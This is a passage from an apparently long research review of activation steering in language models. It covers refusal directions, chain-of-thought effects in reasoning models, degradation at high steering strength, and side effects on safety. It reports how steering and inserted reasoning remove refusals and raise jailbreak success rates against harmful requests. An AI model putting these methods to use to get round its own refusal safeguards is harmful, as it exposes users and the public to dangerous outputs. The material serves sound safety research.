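These failures are hard to interpret because the two contrasts differed in more than the kind of refusal. The safety directions came from requests alone, while the general ones came from requests followed by whole replies. The failures could mean that the behaviour needs many directions, or only that the method for finding them was poor. The experiment also didn't establish whether six or sixty directions would have worked. It does show that a vector for one kind of refusal doesn't necessarily capture another.

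### Refusal and the chain of thought

In reasoning models, part of the refusal is in the text they write before the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful instructions, all of which it refused without steering. They steered the model away from refusal and varied what happened to its chain of thought.

| Steering while answering | Chain of thought | Harmful instructions answered |
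|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

The same vector was far less effective when the model's original chain of thought was still in its context, so that reasoning seems to help the model keep refusing. In the last row, the researchers switched steering off and kept only the reasoning it had produced, and the model still complied about half the time. Much of the vector's effect apparently comes from the text the model writes, as well as from changes to its activations.

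The 70% figure is the least certain. Reasoning models don't normally answer without a chain of thought, so removing it might weaken refusal by itself. A run without steering or reasoning would have tested this, but the comparison didn't include one. The researchers noticed ethical arguments in the original reasoning that were absent from the steered reasoning, but they didn't test whether deleting only those arguments would change the answer. All the results come from one model.

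In the same study, a search for stock phrases found only 36% of the refusals in a set of 50 hand-labelled replies, while a safety classifier found 84%. Counting such phrases, a common method in work on ordinary chat models, can therefore badly underestimate refusal in reasoning models.

Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the reasoning of a second model, GPT-OSS. An argument that a harmless request was dangerous made it refuse in all 7 cases, and arguments in the other direction overturned 6 of 10 refusals. The samples are small, but they also suggest that a refusal can depend on reasoning the model produces after it has read the request.

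### The path a refusal vector takes through the model

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a refusal vector affects later layers. Each attention block contains several attention heads, and each head does two things. It decides how much weight to give to each earlier token, and it copies information from those tokens. Its output at token i is

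outputᵢ = Aᵢ₁c₁ + Aᵢ₂c₂ + … + Aᵢᵢcᵢ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and cⱼ is the information copied from token j. A steering vector could act by changing the weights, the copied information or both.

The researchers steered three models with up to 8 billion parameters while holding one part of the computation at its unsteered value. Freezing the attention weights reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the information that attention copies reduced it by 64%. Cancelling the vector's direct input to the feed-forward blocks reduced the effect by about 45%, so attention is not the only route. These reductions overlap because a change in one layer affects the next, so they don't add up to 100%.

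About 10% of the connections between the models' components were enough to recover 85% of the effect. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues compared a difference-of-means vector with two kinds of trained vector. The three vectors relied on largely the same connections, with an overlap of roughly 90% or more between smaller and larger circuits, even though the cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

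In the experiment, a refusal vector worked almost as well when it couldn't directly change where heads attend. The experiment didn't test whether the vector misses a safety mechanism that depends on attention weights. When a model refuses without steering, its heads presumably have to attend to the dangerous words in the request, and the frozen attention weights still allowed that. The researchers also recalculated the weights for each new token from the steered reply so far, so steering could still influence them through the text. To find a missed mechanism, researchers would have to change the attention weights in an unsteered model and check whether it still refuses.

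### One direction or many

Good evidence shows that a single direction mediates refusal when ordinary chat models face plainly harmful requests. This held in 13 models in 2024 and again in the two that Wang and colleagues tested. The evidence that refusal involves many components mostly concerns other questions, such as how a model detects harm, why it refuses and how it words the refusal. Both views can be right if the single-direction claim is only that the direction controls refusal, not that it accounts for everything behind it.

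*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge, such as when a question is about a person who doesn't exist. Its 213 sets of prompts match each refused request with a similar one that the model could answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most. If both vectors have length one, 85% to 90% of each one's squared length lies along the direction midway between them.

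The remainder grew more distinctive in later layers, where it related to uncertainty in one case and to safety rules in the other. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. If so, one direction could control whether a model refuses without containing its reasons.

The wording of a refusal can also change separately from whether the model refuses. Gemma 2 9B refuses to reveal its system prompt and normally explains that it is a language model. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) added a direction derived from harmful requests. Most of the refusals remained, but words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions.

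The two kinds of refusal also responded to different features. Suppressing the features tied to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused 100% of questions about itself. Suppressing the features tied to questions about itself cut refusals of those questions to 35%, but the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. Each test used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, so the percentages are rough.

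The single-direction result has exceptions even for safety refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that partly removing the refusal direction from OLMo raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and stopped refusing 17 others. A more thorough removal eliminated refusal, but on a different test.

The number of refusal directions also matters when engineers want to preserve refusal while changing something else in a model. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits a model's weights to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger in the prompt. The model lost more safety when the edit protected only one refusal direction than when it protected four.

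## How a strong push degrades text

The side effects of steering depend on the steering strength as well as on what the vector contains. Even a well-made vector ruins the text if the strength is high enough. One plausible reason is that a strong push gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training.

### Activations that no prompt produces

A prompt is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so one could number all possible prompts. At a given layer and token position, each prompt produces one activation, and these activations are scattered points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost always gives an activation that no prompt produces, just as adding 0.37 to a whole number never gives another whole number.

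Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) formalized this idea in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proving that steering almost surely produces activations that come from no prompt. A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. The proof considers the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from another prompt, as a function of the model's weights. This function is very smooth and isn't zero everywhere, so the weights that make it exactly zero have a total probability of zero. This holds for each prompt, and the prompts can be numbered, so the probability that the steered activation matches any of them is at most a sum of zeros, which is zero.

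The theorem covers both random vectors and differences of means. Someone could design a vector that matches another prompt's activation at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next. The proof assumes that the weights started out random, that training took a finite number of steps, and that the functions inside the feed-forward blocks are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. It also assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding could in principle make two activations coincide, especially in quantised models, which store numbers at low precision.

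Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would produce the same activations as steering, using three models with up to about a billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until the activations match. It recovered the prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they instead took the closest match at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

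Leaving the set of reachable activations doesn't prove harm by itself. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it applies to a strength of 0.000001 as much as to a strength of 100, and the smaller push would hardly ever change a word. The harm probably depends on how far the activation has moved from those the model can handle, especially when the vector is far larger than the natural changes in activations. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. Their theorem also doesn't rule out getting the same behaviour without steering. Making Llama 3 8B start its answer with "Here" raised the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 4% to 93%, compared with 99% under steering.

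### What happens as the strength rises

Transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each block and again before they compute the final scores, which limits how far steering can raise those scores. As the steering strength grows, the steering vector makes up more of the rescaled activation, leaving less room for information from the prompt.

A toy example adds the steering vector v = (2, −1, 0) to the activations of two prompts, (1, 2, 4) and (1, 2, −4). The cosine similarity between the two activations is −0.52 without steering and 0.22 at strength 2. At strength 10, the activations are (21, −8, 4) and (21, −8, −4), with a similarity of 0.94, and the model can barely distinguish the prompts. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that, in the limit of increasing strength, the model's output scores don't depend on the prompt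 if the vector is added at every token.

They also analysed a simplified model in which each token belongs to one concept. As the steering strength rises, most tokens of the target concept become more likely and then less likely, because a few tokens take up most of the probability. Tests on real language models showed the same pattern. When they steered towards joy at strength 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

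The analysis also gives the cost of weak steering. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a higher value means worse predictions. Near strength 0 it rises as

ΔCE ≈ cα²

where c depends on the model and the vector and can't be negative. Doubling a weak push therefore roughly quadruples the damage. At high strengths the increase levels off, because the prompt has already stopped mattering. The formula describes average predictions over the training data, so it is compatible with the small gains on particular tests that Yang and colleagues found with weak steering.

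*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) measured the effect on whole answers across 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, formatting rules, and imitations of pirates and public figures. Bas and Novak added a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, at strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 to 100. The target trait usually grew stronger at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then faded, though a minority of behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, kept benefiting from a stronger push. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths.

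In the simplified model, the target concept as a whole keeps getting more likely as the push gets stronger. The judge's scores still fell in the second half of the U, probably because a string of joyful words isn't a joyful answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found settings in which punctuation marks became the most likely tokens, which makes the text unreadable and removes the trait.

Across all of Bas and Novak's trials, steered text averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while written prompts scored about 88 and 80. The steering averages include very strong pushes, so they are a poor guide to well-tuned steering. Steering matched prompting for personality traits, at 90.8 against 87.9, but did much worse for public figures, at 51.4 against 89.1, perhaps because imitating someone like Marie Curie takes knowledge about her as well as a manner of speaking.

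Because of the inverted U, a low trait score can mean either that the push was too weak or that the text had collapsed. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counted harmful answers from Qwen3.5-27B on 313 prompts, with steering at the first 16 layers. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent and only one was harmful. Only 63 answers were coherent at strength 3, and only 4 at strength 5, so at strength 5 at most 4 answers could count as both coherent and harmful.

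Other experiments suggest a similar trade-off. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B's combined score for the target concept, instruction following and fluency was highest at moderate steering strengths. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) reports that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped sharply between steering strengths of 50 and 150 on the paper's own scale.

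How far a user can steer a model depends on how much damage they accept. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested CAA on seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three knowledge and reasoning tests within a set limit. Raj then checked each choice on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five. The check used the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so some settings may have failed because the estimate was uncertain rather than because the damage was large.

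### Loops and gibberish

A common measure of text quality is perplexity, which describes how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, it is about 1.1, and if every token has a probability of 0.001, it is 1,000.

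Incoherent fragments have high perplexity because each token is hard to predict. Low perplexity usually suggests fluent text, but it can also result from a loop. If a text repeats "contentment" over and over, the next word is very easy to predict.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports both kinds of breakdown in nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Jeong added emotion vectors at every layer and set their strength as a fraction of the activation's length. The table compares output perplexity at two strengths for five of the models.

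| Model | Strength 0.005 | Strength 0.05 | Jeong's label for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Coherent |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | Coherent |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Incoherent |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 | Incoherent |

Stronger steering lowered perplexity, normally a sign of better text, in both Gemma models, even though Gemma 3's text had collapsed into repetition. Perplexity fell by a larger factor in Gemma 2, whose text Jeong calls coherent, so no cut-off on the size of the drop could flag Gemma 3 without also flagging Gemma 2. Gemma 2's drop, from 29.8 to 5.0, is also large enough to raise doubts about whether its text was coherent. Detecting repetition requires reading the text or measuring its variety, for example by counting repeated phrases.

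Jeong attributes the loops to the limited capacity of models with a billion parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 has about an eighth as many parameters and stayed coherent. The kind of breakdown varied more with model family than with size, although nine models are too few to show why.

### Late layers break more easily

The choice of layer also affects whether text starts to loop. Srivastav (*Steering the Language Axis*, 2026) steered seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from one language to another, such as from English to Chinese, and tried the full range of layers in 20 combinations of model and direction. Strong steering in the later layers caused some form of failure in all 20, typically starting about three quarters of the way through the network. Repetition rose, and token entropy fell in 19 of the 20, meaning that a few tokens increasingly dominated.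 The final layer was especially bad in only 12 cases, so avoiding it isn't enough.

Measuring only the output language would have missed these failures. On 200 easy science questions, strong steering towards Chinese made Qwen 3.5-2B write Chinese every time, but none of its outputs contained a valid answer. With moderate steering, 98% of the outputs contained Chinese reasoning and 87% contained a valid answer. Of those valid answers, 92.5% were correct, about the same as without steering, so most of the drop in accuracy came from outputs with no valid answer rather than from wrong answers.

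The set-up may exaggerate repetition because the models always chose the most likely token, which tends to produce more loops than random sampling does. At the same strength setting, the push may also have been larger relative to the activation at some layers than at others.

### Why a small part of a vector can do much of the damage

Some directions within a steering vector are much riskier than others. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the risky ones by measuring the curvature of a loss. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the steered model begins its answer with a token typical of the target behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Its slope is how much the loss changes when the steering vector changes slightly, and its curvature is how quickly that slope changes.

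The steering Hessian, H, is the table of all the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the vector, averaged over several prompts. If the vector changes by a small amount u, curvature contributes

½ uᵀHu

to the change in the loss. Directions with large curvature are called sharp, and those with almost none are flat. In the experiments, the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest that the method estimated.

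Suppose the curvature is 1,000 along one direction and 1 along another at right angles to it, and a vector has 3% of its squared length along the sharper direction and the rest along the other. The curvature along the vector is then 0.03 × 1,000 + 0.97 × 1 = 30.97, and the sharper direction contributes 97% of it. Azizi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the CAA vectors they made for four behaviours in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The 15 sharpest directions together held only 1% to 5% of the vectors' squared length.

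Curvature measures how sensitive the output is, not which way the behaviour will move. Azizi and colleagues argue that later layers amplify sharp directions differently for each prompt, so the effect of these directions is erratic and can outweigh the intended effect. When they steered with only the sharp part of the vector, the first token favoured the opposite behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs across all 36 settings. For refusal in Llama, the rate was 100% at every layer they tried. The lower rates are weak evidence, because random vectors gave 60% to 86% in most settings.

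Projecting out the sharp part barely changes the vector, which typically keeps a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original. The cleaned vectors nevertheless did better in all 25 settings in which the models wrote longer answers. The difference was largest for vectors meant to make models refuse harmful requests:

| Model | Refusals without steering | With the CAA vector | With the cleaned vector |
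|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The cleaned vector also kept Llama's next-token probabilities three to four times closer to normal, by a standard measure of divergence. Cleaning isn't a safety measure in itself, because it can also make a reversed vector better at stopping refusals. Qwen failed to refuse 80% of harmful requests with the reversed cleaned vector, compared with 68% with the reversed CAA vector. Removing too many directions can also worsen results. For sycophancy in Llama, removing five directions worked best, and removing 25 worked less well.

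The comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because Azizi and colleagues built each CAA vector from only 20 pairs of examples, while Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds. Azizi and colleagues also scored the target behaviour and not coherence in their main tests, so those tests don't establish how much more readable the text became. The theory describes only small changes around a vector at strength 1, so the evidence for improvements in longer answers at higher strengths is purely experimental.

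### Combining vectors and moving them to new tasks

Users may want several traits at once, but every extra vector adds to the push. If four vectors of equal length are at right angles, their sum is twice as long as any one of them. Averaging them instead makes the total push half as long as a single vector, but each trait then gets only a quarter of its original push.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 traits of writing style, such as formal tone, emojis and rhyme. They tuned the layer and strength for each trait separately and then combined the vectors in several ways. The table gives the results for pairs of traits, scored from 0 to 100. The trait columns show the change from steering for one trait at a time.

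| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: trait | Qwen2.5-7B: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: trait | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with overlap removed | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each vector at its own layer | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit-length vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit-length vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

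With two traits, no method kept both at full strength, and one often dominated. With four, most methods no longer produced the requested styles at all. Steering with the average of unit-length vectors gave more coherent text as the number of traits grew, as expected, because the push shrank.

Subbiah and colleagues also used vectors tuned on short questions to steer summaries and emails. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries, although tweet style became stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because the two kinds of task had different judges and scales.

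Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that steering vectors made from multiple-choice questions worked on further questions of that kind. On 540 more realistic questions, the vectors had no obvious effect on the target behaviours, but coherence still fell as the steering strength rose.

### Whether larger models leave less room

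A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, suggests that the usable range of steering strengths narrows as models grow. The push must be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but not so strong that the text breaks down. Better recovery in larger models could eliminate this range.

The post describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl, with five simple Python problems as a check for damage. Smaller models gave this wrong answer at steering strengths that left their coding ability largely intact. Larger models became incoherent before they gave it. Two more factual questions, tried only on the three smallest models, showed the same trend.

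This evidence is weak because it comes from three facts, one model family and vectors made from single pairs of words. The author suspects that false facts are unusually hard to steer towards, perhaps because larger models store facts more redundantly. Commenters recommended better vectors and steering at more layers. One reported no clear limit with a different method in Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters.

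In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that the models sometimes recovered while the steering continued. They broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less often.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* that a refusal vector had less effect in larger models. On their fitted curve, the peak effect is about 0.21 for 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. The formula adds little to these results, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three points. A weaker effect also doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of usable steering strengths, since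 a larger model might tolerate a stronger push.

Results from Hao and colleagues support that possibility. Steering increased the target behaviours at strengths up to 2 in Llama 3 8B and up to 6 in the 70B model. The peak effect was about the same in both, and the larger model's coherence fell more slowly. On MMLU, however, the larger model did worse. At strength 2, with vectors made from 55 examples, it scored 7.4% below its baseline, while the 8B model scored 3.2% above its own. A better test of the hypothesis would set a fixed limit on lost coherence and accuracy, as Raj did for accuracy alone, and compare the largest behavioural change possible within that limit at each model size.

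## How steering one behaviour changes others, including refusal

Steering also has side effects at strengths that leave the text fluent and on topic. These are easier to overlook because each answer looks normal on its own. For example, a model steered to write valid JSON can start answering harmful requests that it used to refuse.

### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues made the broadest measurement so far of how steering one behaviour changes others. They built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours, including empathy, the use of analogies and strictness about refusing, from about 50 pairs of prompts each. They tested the vectors on the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models and on Qwen2.5-7B. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed their intended behaviour, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

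The 96 test prompts included ambiguous requests, coding problems, messages from upset users and borderline-harmful questions. For each vector, the researchers first found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed intact, meaning that perplexity rose by at most 20% and the answers weren't too repetitive. They generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths within that range. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

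For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j as the strength of vector i changed. The average slope over the prompts, Mᵢⱼ, is one entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix. Multiplying it by the width of the strength range, wᵢ, gives the total effect:

Δᵢⱼ = wᵢMᵢⱼ

If steering strength ranges from −0.04 to 0.04 and the score rises by 5 points per unit of strength, the effect is 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 points.

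Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, depending on the model, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, though this number varied widely between vectors. In the smaller Gemma model, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed 9. The largest effect in that model was a 1.09-point increase in unsolicited suggestions when steering towards clear explanations of policy. Only 7% of the significant effects in the smaller Gemma model exceeded half a point, compared with 22% to 23% in the other two models.

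A single pattern, running from elaborate to terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. It amounts to the approximation

Δᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ

where aᵢ is how much vector i makes the model elaborate, and bⱼ is how strongly the score for behaviour j responds to elaboration. Suppose a vector has a = 0.8. It would raise the score for giving examples by 0.8 points if b is 1 for that behaviour, and lower the score for punchy writing by 0.4 points if b is −0.5. Vectors with quite different purposes can therefore have similar side effects, because each of them also makes the model say more or less.

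The pattern doesn't seem to come from the scoring itself. When Ong and colleagues scored unsteered answers for the same behaviours, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. Changes in answer length accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the effects. However, 43% to 50% of the significant effects came mainly from something other than the axis. Effects on safety behaviours depended less on the axis in the Gemma models than in Qwen.

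The overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry. A second judge model ranked a sample of the answers in much the same order as the first, but one of the researchers, who also rated answers, agreed closely with the judge on only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

### Side effects that are not mutual

Steering a model towards behaviour A can strengthen behaviour B even though steering towards B weakens A. Among pairs of behaviours with a significant effect in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes its caveats, while a model pushed to admit uncertainty tends to end its answer after doing so. The opposite signs are unlikely to be noise, because when Ong and colleagues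 split the prompts into random halves, both signs held up in both halves for 95% to 100% of these pairs.

The usual way to predict side effects is to calculate the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This measure is symmetric, so it predicts the same effect on behaviour B from steering A as on A from steering B, and it must be wrong about one of them if the two effects have opposite signs. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours left out of the fitting. The best of several refined versions reached 23%, and which version was best varied by model.

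### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues developed a forecasting method that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It needs only ordinary, unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model, and has three steps:

1. Record the activations at the layer where steering will take place and at a layer four or five further on. Fit a linear map, W, that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
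2. Fit a linear probe, rⱼ, for each behaviour. The probe estimates the judge's score for that behaviour from the later activations.
3. Send the steering vector through the map and compare the result with the probe. The forecast is (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ. A positive value means that steering should strengthen behaviour j, and a negative value that it should weaken it.

The layers between the steering vector and the probe can reverse the predicted effect on a behaviour. Suppose activations are two-dimensional, the steering vector is (1, 0) and the probe is (1, 1). Their dot product is 1, which predicts that steering will strengthen the behaviour. If the layers in between turn the vector into (0.5, −1), the dot product becomes −0.5, which predicts that steering will weaken it.

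The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose side effects it had not been given, using only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could reliably detect. They flagged the largest 10% of predicted effects. The method predicted the right direction for 68% of these in the smaller Gemma model, 78% in the larger one and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time.

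The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity was much smaller on this test. Of the effects flagged by cosine similarity, 66%, 75% and 67% were correct, and the difference between the methods was within the margin of error in every model. The forecast was more clearly better at ranking side effects overall, and it also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

When the forecast flagged a tenth of its predictions, it caught only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of effects. For the large effects it caught, it predicted the direction correctly at least 90% of the time. Flagging half of all predictions caught 62% to 69% of the large effects. A simple average of how much each behaviour had moved under other vectors was better at finding the largest effects, but calculating it requires many steering experiments. The forecast can help researchers decide what to test first, but they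 still need to run the tests.

### Steering that targets safety directly

Ong and colleagues mostly steered everyday traits of an assistant. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered safety-related behaviours and measured what else changed. Their 17 datasets cover seven areas: harmful answers, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered in three of these areas, making models answer harmful requests more often, hallucinate less or show less bias.

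The study compared five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. CAA adds a difference-of-means vector, and two other methods add a vector found from the main axes of variation in the activations. Directional ablation and affine concept editing remove a difference-of-means direction, and affine concept editing also adds back a fixed baseline amount of it.

Siu and colleagues summarise side effects in a measure they call entanglement:

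entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The mean covers all datasets outside the steered area. If three scores stay the same and a fourth falls by 20 points, entanglement is √(400/4) = 10. It is also 10 if all four scores change by 10 points, so one severe failure can give the same result as several moderate ones. Improvements and declines also count equally.

Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever area the researchers steered. Entanglement there exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other models. For reasoning it stayed below 2%. The results for particular behaviours were often surprising:

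- **Harmful answers.** Steering models to answer harmful requests also made them more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations unnecessarily. Llama became much more willing to agree with toxic statements and did worse on moral dilemmas, while Qwen hardly changed on either. In both models, ablation reduced "sneaking", a habit of subtly shifting an opinion while rewording it.
- **Hallucination.** Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In one setting that was meant to limit side effects, Llama also became partly willing to answer harmful requests.
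- **Bias.** Steering against bias changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. In one Qwen setting, reducing stereotyped guesses made the model worse at rejecting openly toxic statements.

Side effects also depended on the steering method. Steering Llama away from inventing facts with CAA made it contradict supplied texts more often, while using a vector from the main axis of variation made it do so less often. Affine concept editing gave the best trade-off for increasing harmful answers, with 6 to 9 points of intended change per point of entanglement. Steering against hallucination gave less than one point of improvement per point of entanglement in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, and in four of those it made hallucination worse.

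These results come from a fairly cautious set-up, because the researchers excluded vectors that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions. Without that filter, entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled.

### Harmless aims that weaken refusal

A developer who steers a model only to make it more useful might not think to test its safety. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) examined this situation in *Steering Externalities*, using two vectors made entirely from harmless data. They made the compliance vector by pairing 100 harmless instructions with the beginning of a refusal and the beginning of a helpful reply, and the JSON vector by comparing instructions with and without a request to answer in JSON.

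Both vectors had the intended effect. The compliance vector reduced Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%. Xiong and colleagues then gave the models 400 harmful requests, both as written and with an automated attack that repeatedly reworded each request in response to the model's answers. The attacker had no access to the vectors or activations. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer.

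| Model | Harmful requests | Unsteered | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | As written | 0.0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Under attack | 77.0% | 88.8% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | As written | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Under attack | 71.0% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 7B | As written | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 7B | Under attack | 71.0% | 90.2% | 93.5% |

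The JSON result is more striking than the compliance result because an output format has no obvious connection with safety. The compliance vector comes from harmless requests, but it is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so its effect on refusal is unsurprising. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* also reports that vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning weaken safety.

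Xiong and colleagues call steering a "force multiplier" for attacks, but their figures only partly support this. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers by 36.5 percentage points when the requests were as written and by 10.2 under attack. In the other two models, the increase was about the same in both conditions. The attack alone already succeeded so often that there was little room for a larger increase. Steering still removed most of Llama 2's remaining resistance, reducing the share of requests it withstood under attack from 23% to about 6%. With two other automated attacks on Llama 2, compliance steering raised the success rate from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%. Those tests used only 50 requests, so the increases amount to 5 and 7 additional harmful answers.

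The researchers trace the damage to the first few tokens of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first k tokens) × P(remaining tokens, given the first k)

A model usually refuses after opening with an apology and answers after opening with a helpful phrase or an opening bracket. Steering therefore needs to change only the opening to affect refusal. To test this, Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models at each position. The difference was largest at the first few tokens, then quickly settled at a lower level. This account also fits Mishra and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3 8B, in which forcing the answer to begin with "Here" nearly eliminated refusals.

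Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes the model represent harmful requests as harmless. In a two-dimensional plot of late-layer activations, the compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful requests across a line separating them from harmless ones, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. This is weaker evidence, because t-SNE, the plotting method, distorts distances, and crossing the line needn't mean that the model no longer represents a request as harmful.

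### Losses that ordinary harmful prompts miss

In that study, the damage was visible on unmodified harmful requests, but this isn't always the case. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. To protect safety, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of desired behaviour and chose the steering strength that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

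The table gives their results for difference-of-means vectors. A higher safety score means that a classifier found less harmful content in the answers. For the last column, the researchers combined 100 harmful requests with each of 25 known jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Harmless but alarming questions answered | Safety score, ordinary harmful requests | Safety score, with jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
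| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

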